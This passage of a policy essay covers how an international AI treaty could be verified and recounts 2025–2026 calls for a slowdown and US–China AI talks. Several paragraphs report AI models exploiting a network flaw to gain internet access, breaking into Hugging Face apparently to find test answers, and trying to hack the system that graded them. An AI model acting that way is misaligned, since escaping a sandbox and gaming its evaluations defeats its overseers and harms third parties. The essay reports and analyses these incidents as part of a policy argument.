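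The draft's timetable is inconsistent. One article gives members 120 days to find and declare every cluster above the limit. Under the schedule in an appendix, they would find clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, more than 1,000 by day 10 and more than 100 by day 100, but would have two years to find the rest. A government acting in good faith could therefore miss the 120-day deadline by more than a year, and its rivals would have to decide whether it was slow or cheating.

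New chips should be easier to track. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) guessed that about three factories in the world made the main component of AI chips. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. They would also need access in China, which is developing its own supply chain.

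In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider tracking chips more reliable than searching for secret data centres. A developer can divide a training run among several buildings but still has to obtain the chips.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors who have found a data centre still need to know whether it is answering customers' questions, which the treaty allows, or training a forbidden model. They could use the fact that thousands of chips training one model have to keep exchanging large updates to its weights, whereas a group of chips answering questions mostly sends and receives text, which is far less data. Scher and Thiergart suggest connecting chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The data centre could then serve customers but would be very inefficient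 at large-scale training.

Inspectors could also ask for a log of everything the chips had done and repeat a sample of the work to see whether the results matched. To do this without exposing trade secrets, they would need a computer that both governments trusted, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Future chips might report their own location and activity, but Scher and colleagues expect a secure version to take two to five years. Until then, monitoring would rely on people and cameras at the site. If inspectors could not tell what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch those chips off.

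Any of these methods might fail, so researchers want to combine them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification. Some use the chips themselves or equipment around them, and others rely on people.

For undeclared sites, the draft borrows challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention and tightens the deadline, requiring the accused country to admit inspectors within 24 hours. But the Executive Council would have to approve each inspection unanimously, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The chemical convention gives no government such a veto. The veto would make the AI treaty easier to sign than Baruch's plan was, but each of the two governments would have to rely on its own spies to find out what the other was hiding.

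### Checking the research

Limits on chips would not stop researchers from finding better ways to use them. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 improvements in training methods used in two large models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half needed fewer than 8 H100-equivalents to develop, well under the draft's limit of 16. Barnett concludes that limits on computing alone are unlikely to slow such progress dramatically.

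The draft therefore restricts research as well. Members would ban or monitor work that could make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. They would also restrict work on better AI chips and on methods for training across scattered sites, because both would make cheating easier. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, would stay legal if it did not advance general abilities. Scher and colleagues cite the "born secret" rule for nuclear weapons as one precedent.

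*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, June 2026) lists 28 ways to help governments enforce such a ban and check one another's compliance.

| Purpose | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Finding covert projects | 8 | Rewards for whistleblowers, spying, interviews with researchers, search warrants, sting operations |
| Monitoring declared organisations | 12 | Resident auditors, AI that reviews code, advance approval of research plans, tests for unexplained gains in ability |
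| Checking what declared chips do | 5 | Reviews of training code and data, monitoring of what users ask models to do, lists of approved models |
| Keeping dangerous tools from spreading | 3 | Preventing AI that can do AI research, securing the weights of any that exists, guarding algorithms and data |

Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be best at exposing covert projects. As a model for rewarding informants, he cites an American programme that offers people who report financial fraud 10% to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for frontier research, so governments could keep track of many of them. Because most people and companies obey the law and investors would leave, he also guesses that outlawing the research would cut the effort going into it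 to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls this figure speculative.

Reviews of training code could catch cheating even if secret research on a better algorithm had gone unnoticed. A team might invent the algorithm on eight chips but would want a large data centre to make full use of it. If inspectors reviewed the code at every large data centre, they would notice the unfamiliar method. This would not work against a government with a large data centre that inspectors had not found.

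In his 2025 talk, Scher called verifying the research ban one of the plan's weak points and described the list of methods as "to some extent a kitchen sink approach". The 2026 paper is more systematic, but several of its methods are still ideas. Polygraphs are on the list even though scientists have not shown that they work reliably for screening.

### If algorithms keep improving

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by about a factor of three each year. If this continued for four years, a model that needs 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP today would need about one eighty-first as much. Sixteen chips could then train it in 18 days instead of four years. Sudden advances are harder to plan for. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven on its own.

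Scher and colleagues reply that the research ban would stop most of this progress, and that the technical body could immediately lower the limits for 30 days if it saw a danger. But if the ban failed, the limits would have to keep falling until they covered ordinary home computers. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try. They also admit that a completely different approach to AI that needs little computing power could defeat the treaty.

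A cheat could also split the training across many small sites. A hundred sites with 16 chips each would have 1,600 chips in total, with no site above the limit. The draft counts chips that work together as one cluster wherever they are, but inspectors would first have to discover that the sites were connected. Ordinary internet links would slow the training a great deal, but even at a tenth of normal efficiency, the hundred sites would reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about five months. Scher and Thiergart consider advances in distributed training one of the main difficulties for any agreement, and suggest that inspectors may therefore need to monitor fairly small data centres.

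### Models that already exist

No treaty could recall an open-weight model, since anyone may have a copy of its weights. Scher and colleagues accept that people would keep using these models and try only to prevent big improvements to them, through a separate limit of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP on further training. The 16-chip rule protects this limit less well than the main one, because a determined group could reach 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in about five months with 16 unmonitored chips.

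This matters more if the released models can do AI research themselves. Scher and colleagues thought the AI that existed when they wrote was not obviously able to advance superintelligence much, so they could let people run it fairly freely and concentrate their restrictions on training. That assumption quickly became outdated. Unreleased models found new attacks on cryptography in 2026, and Scher now expects AI to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect.

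Inspectors would then have to know what people were asking finished models to do, which is more intrusive than checking for large training runs. They would also have to monitor nearly all chips, because running a model takes relatively few. A covert project would need only a copy of a capable model and somewhere to run it, and Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. The one advantage he sees is that close surveillance of an AI raises fewer legal and moral objections than surveillance of a person.

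### Smuggled and rented chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought in between 100,000 and 1 million H100s. Even if the number were only 100,000 and inspectors recovered 98% of them, the remaining 2,000 could complete a forbidden training run in under two weeks. Under the draft, inspectors would investigate repair shops and resellers, pose as buyers, and pay owners to hand chips in. These methods would work best with help from the Chinese government, which would have to be willing to expose its own citizens' illegal chips.

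Chinese companies also legally rented access to chips they could not buy. Data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand bought large numbers of them and rented out the computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the US Commerce Department had advised that renting out computing power, like remote use of software, was not an export.

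The department reversed this policy with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know the data centre will give a company based in China, or in about twenty other countries, more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that data centres that link their computers count as one. Data centres already giving such customers more than the set amount have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The department also claims that an earlier rule had forbidden these rentals since 2023, which surprised companies that had relied on the department's advice.

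The threshold equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is 47 times the draft treaty's limit for unmonitored chips. A Chinese company that rented just under the threshold could reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about a month. The rule may still slow Chinese competitors, which need far more computing than that, but it was not designed to stop anyone from training a model of the size the treaty would forbid.

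The rule and the treaty also have different aims. The rule holds back China and leaves American companies free to continue, so it gives China no reason to cooperate. Under the treaty, who rents the chips would matter less, because inspectors could see what the chips were doing. The draft would even let companies from non-member countries rent monitored chips. Still, the American rule requires data centres to find out who their customers are and who owns those customers, and a treaty could use those records.

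### What inspectors would learn

To check the size of a training run, an inspector might need to know how many chips a company has, how it connects them and when they are busy. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that this information would also reveal how fast a country could expand its computing, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. A rival could also store harmless-looking records and learn more from them years later with better AI.

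Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, expects a vicious circle in which a government that fears spying gives inspectors less information, and its rival, left with more doubt, demands closer inspection. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not seismologists' figures. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

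Scher and colleagues propose some safeguards for sensitive information. Inspectors could not take data out of a training site, and sensitive facilities could have more automatic monitoring and fewer foreign visitors. But a government planning to cheat would probably do so at a military site, where the exception for sensitive facilities would help it most.

Another part of the draft, however, would require the technical body to give the American and Chinese governments everything it learned, unfiltered, for verification efforts that build on their intelligence services. This might reassure the two governments about each other, but a French or Indian company would have less reason to welcome it. Daley recommends nearly the opposite. He wants a system that separates the finding on whether a country complied from all other information, and lets the inspected country check what inspectors collected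 and kept. He admits that nobody knows whether this can work against a determined state.

### The costs of stopping

Scher and colleagues acknowledge their plan's drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and companies and financial markets would lose money. In his talk, Scher compared AI with CFCs, the refrigerants that governments phased out to protect the ozone layer. The CFC market was worth about $10 billion at the time, while Nvidia's shares alone were worth $4 trillion in August 2025. The first figure is annual sales and the second is share value, so the true gap is smaller, but AI companies still have far more to lose.

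People could still use existing models, and the technical body could approve larger training runs for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars. That would not fully answer Max More's objection that a ban would leave diseases uncured. Scher and colleagues answer that governments would not accept a 10% risk of extinction from anything else. This is persuasive to someone who accepts the 10% estimate, but much less so to someone who thinks the risk is tiny.

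The treaty would also give governments new powers over their own citizens. Officials could follow the careers of AI researchers, read their code, place auditors in their companies and perhaps imprison them for publishing an idea. Scher warns that without strong safeguards, governments could misuse some of these methods for political repression. But according to the draft, racing is worse, because a group of perhaps one to ten people might gain unrivalled power by being the first to build a superintelligence that obeyed them.

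That reply doesn't fit well with the rest of the case for the treaty. Scher and colleagues think developers are not on track to make a superintelligence obey anyone, so by their account the race is more likely to end in extinction than in dictatorship. Extinction would be a stronger reason to stop, but a reader who doubts that risk has to weigh a definite increase in surveillance against a concentration of power that might not happen, and could reasonably support or oppose the treaty.

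### Chemistry or biology

For inspectors, training a frontier model is closer to chemistry than to biology, at least for now. Chemical inspectors concentrate on a short list of substances, and AI inspectors could concentrate on specialised chips, which come from a few factories and cannot reproduce as microbes do. Daley places frontier computing somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology. Data centres are harder to inspect than most chemical plants, though, because one building can serve banks, hospitals and an army at the same time. This is why Vaynman and Volpe group general-purpose AI with biotechnology.

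Research on algorithms is much more like biology. A few people with a few chips can do it, the forbidden work looks much like the permitted work, and the result may be an idea short enough to email. Inspectors at germ laboratories have the same trouble. Copying and running a capable model is also closer to biology, because one stolen copy can become thousands.

How well inspections would work therefore depends on when governments agree to them. While progress still takes thousands of chips and a limited number of human experts, inspectors can count both. Scher warned in 2025 that a treaty might come too late, after chips had spread further and AI had taken over the research. He added that announcing a treaty a year ahead would give governments time to put some chips aside.

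## Calls for a slowdown and the US–China talks of 2025 and 2026

Since October 2025, people have asked governments and companies to restrain AI in several ways, and most have asked for much less than the draft treaty would require. The American and Chinese presidents took up the subject in September 2026 and agreed to talk, but they did not agree to a ban or a slower pace.

| Date | Who | What they asked for |
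|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Scientists and public figures | A ban on superintelligence until two conditions are met |
| July 2026 | Employees of AI companies | The means to slow AI research, but no slowdown yet |
| September 2026 | Dario Amodei of Anthropic | A slower pace, without a halt |
| September 2026 | Senator Bernie Sanders | A treaty with a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence |
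| November 2026 | Amodei again | A law to slow the pace, with power to block risky training |
| November 2026 | Andy Burnham, the British prime minister | Human control of AI, disclosure of risks and independent checks |

### A ban, then brakes

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, and none did. On 22 October 2025 it released the one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that this will be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The ban would cover less than the proposed pause but could last much longer.

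More than 71,000 people have signed the one-sentence call for a ban on superintelligence, including Prince Harry, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Center for AI Safety counted five Nobel laureates among the signatories and called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The statement was easier to agree on than a treaty would be, because signatories did not have to say who would enforce the ban or how many scientists would have to dissent before there was no consensus.

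Des Browne, a former British defence secretary who signed, has since proposed in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that Britain start by banning superintelligence on its own soil and then recruit other countries. He thinks all governments should be able to agree in principle, because none of them gains from a machine that nobody can control. That argument works only if they all believe the machine would be uncontrollable, because a government that expects to control it has a great deal to gain.

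In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies made a more modest request in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning AI that does AI research. They wrote that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone, an argument game theorists had been making for years.

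The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that the signatories asked for a way to slow AI development without asking anyone to slow down yet. This allowed people to sign even if they disagreed about whether anyone ever should. Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but he thought having a plan would be better than panicking.

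A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed an accident that made the request look less theoretical. During a test on a set of hacking problems, two of its models found an unknown flaw in the company's network and used it to reach a computer with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently after inferring that it might hold the answers. Altman then said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*).

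### Amodei's plan

Amodei (2026) went further in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of AI agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over computers across the whole internet.

He proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators the same access as its employees, as some banks do with supervisors, so that they could check whether the company kept its promises. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI improves. He acknowledged that some of this would be legally difficult without government help, since competition law often forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with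 authoritarian ones.

Amodei argued that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the danger, though he did not want anyone to halt training. He thought the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones.

Altman agreed, and said OpenAI would also take in evaluators. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with both, wrote "Dario is right", although Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Musk also said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Keeping them private would slow only the products, and it would widen the gap between what companies have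 and what everyone else can use, as in the secret training Kokotajlo warned about.

On 29 September, six technology executives, including Amodei, Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, signed an accord with Trump at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary. Companies would monitor their models, have an internal team and an outside auditor check the monitoring, and put a board committee in charge. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord adopts Amodei's idea of outside scrutiny but does not limit how fast companies develop AI.

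By November Amodei wanted a law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined one that would require risk assessments, outside testing and resident evaluators, and would let the government block risky training. A company with a much stronger model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". In January his main objection to a pause had been that nobody could enforce it.

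Sanders was the one prominent American politician to ask for both a pause and a ban. Common Dreams reported that, on the weekend Amodei's first essay came out, Sanders urged Trump to negotiate a treaty with China's president, Xi Jinping, as Reagan and Gorbachev had done over nuclear missiles in 1987. A pause on advanced AI would be harder to negotiate, because it would stop the main thing the United States and China are competing over, whereas Reagan and Gorbachev gave up one class of missile and kept thousands of other nuclear weapons.

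### What OpenAI did alone

OpenAI has stopped work twice without waiting for a rival to do the same. On 18 August 2026 it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results, according to Axios. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because one of them had gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, after the model did badly in tests of whether it behaved as intended.

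So a company can stop during a race, at least briefly. The second pause lasted 11 days. If AI's abilities double every seven months, as Fist and colleagues say they do in software development, a rival that kept working would have improved its AI by less than 4% in that time. OpenAI also decided for itself when to resume, and released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

These pauses resemble a factory closing to repair a fault, where the manager knows roughly what to fix and expects to reopen. But nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe, so a pause until somebody does might last decades, and a company that paused alone would probably lose its investors long before then.

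### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. *President Trump's AI Leadership is winning support* (Salvador, 2026) quotes Trump as saying after the May meeting that they had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails" on AI.

In September, the White House released a fact sheet on two commitments the United States and China had made on AI. The governments would hold a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and set up a channel for contacting each other about incidents, according to the fact sheet as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) lists the same two commitments. The Arabic news site Arab48 noted that the White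 House had not said how the channel would work, which agencies would run it or what counted as an incident.

The American text calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The term has nothing to do with a ban on machines that outdo people at everything. The White House said both countries had agreed to use the term. China's foreign ministry said that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and Xinhua kept writing "AI".

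Trump's public statements suggested that he did not favor restraint. Before the September meeting, he said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also", according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Afterwards, he told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that he claimed a lead of at least a year and said he would not share the technology with China while ahead.

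The November meeting was warmer in tone but produced even less in writing. China promised greater cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Trump said the two had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. On the same trip, he told other Pacific leaders that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported. The details of the incident channel were still unsettled.

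Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, made the most specific claim. He told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that AI should not act alone in "major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Voice of America found no written statement from either government that included this. Xinhua reported only that Xi wanted AI to remain under human control. In November 2024, by contrast, both governments published President Biden's agreement with Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement covers far less than the one Bessent described, but each government can cite it to the other.

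An incident channel could still be useful. If an AI agent from an American company broke into a Chinese power grid, the US government would want to tell China quickly that nobody had ordered it. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before they first limited their missile launchers, so a modest start doesn't rule out a serious agreement later, though it does little to bring one closer.

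### What China has asked for

Chinese leaders have called for human control of AI and for cooperation, but they have not asked anyone to slow down. In September, Xi told Trump that the two countries should "draw on each other’s strengths, not guard against each other" and work together to prevent misuse, according to *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that in November he called for closer coordination against safety risks.

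A country can keep AI under human control and still develop it as fast as possible, or at least intend to, so Trump may have been right that China also wanted to carry on. But Xi did not say so in his published remarks, where he showed more concern about the risks than Trump did in his.

Some official Chinese writing expresses more alarm. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that a runaway increase in their intelligence could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The same month, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up its AI legislation. The essay does not set out a negotiating position,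 but it makes it harder to argue that Beijing has never considered the danger.

Other Chinese officials treat American talk of danger as part of the rivalry. In September, Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, complained of "fearmongering, confrontation, and vicious competition". The commerce ministry had just accused the United States of "seeking to monopolize computing power", according to Common Dreams. Two weeks later, Trump claimed of China that "they want to stop our progress because we're leading". Each government can dismiss a proposed slowdown as the other's attempt to win.

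### The Manchester Compact and the polls

On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon begin improving itself without human direction. Britain will lead the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027, and Burnham wants to use that year to negotiate a "Manchester Compact". The prime minister's office says the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use.

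None of that requires a ban or a slower pace, which should make it easier to sign. Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British law on AI, according to Business Quarter. Browne wanted Britain to ban superintelligence at home first. That would require a sacrifice from Britain and show that it was serious, but a British ban would stop little by itself because most of the leading developers are in the United States and China.

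The American public is more worried about AI than its president is. In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October 2026, 64% of adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and only 8% said it was developing too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll the month before, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data.

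These questions measured worry, and respondents did not have to weigh a ban against cheaper medicine or a Chinese lead in AI. In a 32-country survey, Ipsos found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. The Future of Life Institute would keep its proposed ban until there was strong public support for superintelligence, but it did not say what should happen if one country's public agreed years before another's.

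### The sceptics

Trump objects that "whoever wins AI, wins". He has also called warnings of catastrophe a "hoax", according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*. In the race example near the start, racing is the sensible choice for someone who believes, as he does, that the prize is enormous and the risk close to zero. Evidence about the risk might change his mind, but better inspections would not. So far, the accidents of 2026 have changed company executives' views more than his.

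Chang Jun Yan, who teaches military studies in Singapore, thinks a deal between Washington and Beijing is "next to impossible" because both regard AI as central to their security. But the United States and the Soviet Union regarded nuclear weapons the same way, and still limited them once each had enough missiles to destroy the other and satellites could count them. Neither condition holds for AI at present, so Chang is probably right about the near future.

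David Sacks, who advises Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios, meaning that companies would get the government to write rules that protect them from competitors. Karpf (2026) has different politics but shares some of this suspicion in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. He welcomes regulation, but he notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he doesn't want Amodei deciding how fast everyone else may go.

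The charge fits the audits and resident evaluators better than the 60-to-90-day wait. Audits and evaluators cost a small company proportionally more than a large one, so they could protect Anthropic from newcomers. The wait would first delay whichever company had the strongest model, which might well be Anthropic. Sacks also leaves out the capture that could happen without a law, since the signatories of the voluntary accord will meet regularly to write the industry's standards themselves.

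### Why China might refuse second place

According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants China to coordinate on safety but also wants to keep advanced chips from it, and he says no slowdown should let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies. That position is reasonable for an American who fears what the Chinese government would do with superintelligence, but the Chinese government could see it as an offer to stay behind permanently.

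Whether a deal would do this depends on what it limits. A limit on speed preserves the leader's advantage, because the country behind can never catch up if both improve at the same permitted rate. A fixed ceiling, such as the draft treaty's limit on training, lets the country behind keep improving until it reaches the same level. China therefore has reason to prefer a ceiling, and the United States a speed limit. A ceiling below what both can already do would hold them to the same level, but the leader would give up its whole lead.

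A country would also accept a riskier race if restraint would keep it in second place. In the earlier example, both sides preferred mutual restraint to a race once the chance of catastrophe passed about 2.4%. If restraint means permanent inferiority, and China dislikes that as much as losing the race, it would prefer to race until the chance reached about 7.3%. But the example assumes each side is equally likely to win, and a country that expected to lose would be more willing to accept second place.

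Countries have accepted a lesser position in arms treaties before. In 1922 Japan agreed to a battleship fleet three-fifths the size of the American or the British one. Its navy resented the ratio, and Japan asked for equality in the 1930s before leaving the treaty system at the end of 1936. China denounced another unequal treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as a superpower monopoly and joined only in 1992, although the treaty let it keep its nuclear weapons.

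The United States has the opposite worry. If it leads by a year and only American companies have to wait, four 90-day waits would use up nearly all of its lead. Amodei's proposal could therefore slow American companies alone for a while, but not for many generations of models.

### Terms that do not need trust

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Shlomit Wagman (2026), a Harvard fellow who used to run Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues that the two governments can reach an agreement without trusting each other or sharing any values. Neither would benefit from losing control of AI, so Wagman thinks they should negotiate only about that. They would agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing much more of its own research, trying harder to manipulate its tests, or suddenly using far more computing power. If the signs showed that danger was outpacing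 safeguards, each country would slow or pause particular kinds of work.

This avoids a dispute over a permanent limit on the pace of development, but the warning signs would be hard to define. When Wagman wrote in September, Amodei had just described AI speeding up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had tried to hack the system that graded them. Depending on how negotiators defined the signs, the slowdown might begin as soon as the agreement took effect, which would make governments reluctant to sign, or only after something much worse had happened.

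Wagman accepts that no one can verify everything. She wants cheating to be detectable and damaging enough to the cheater that complying is the better choice. Controls against money laundering offer a partial model. She once chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that reviews countries' controls and publicly lists those with serious weaknesses. Banks elsewhere then treat customers from the listed countries with suspicion. The prospect of being listed frightens small countries, which need foreign banks, but it is much harder to frighten the United States or China this way. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the task force suspended Russia's membership but declined to blacklist the country.

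In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib agree that China will refuse a deal that makes it permanently second. They want the United States to pressure China directly into a mutual deal, using "the threat of throttling". China's supply of computing power is the obvious target, since Washington already restricts it.

A threat like this works only if China can end it by agreeing. In November the US government issued its rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies three days before Trump met Xi. It did not publicly offer to withdraw the rule in return for restraint. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, and China can cut off supplies too. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, metals that electronics makers need. If each country restricted the other's supplies, the result might be a deal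 or just a worse trade war. American pressure would also support the commerce ministry's claim that the real aim is a monopoly.

Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, propose preparing for a slowdown without committing to one. They are unsure whether a slowdown would do more good than harm, partly because a government might regulate badly. Fist and colleagues therefore chose measures that should be worth having even if automated research proves harmless. They wanted to avoid penalising cautious companies and countries, or creating a regulator that could concentrate power in a few firms. If a slowdown became necessary, they would set thresholds for dangerous automation, then give companies reasons to move people and computers from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI.

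The Institute for Progress also wants American officials to use the new dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify them. That would give the talks a definite task. But Fist and colleagues also want to extend the American lead to gain time and bargaining power, and a larger lead would give China more to fear from a deal that preserves it.

Preparation could become an excuse for never deciding, and Sanders would presumably say it already has. But some preparation has to start before a decision is made. Chips that securely report their own activity will take years to develop, so governments that start work on them only after a disaster would have to begin any slowdown without them.
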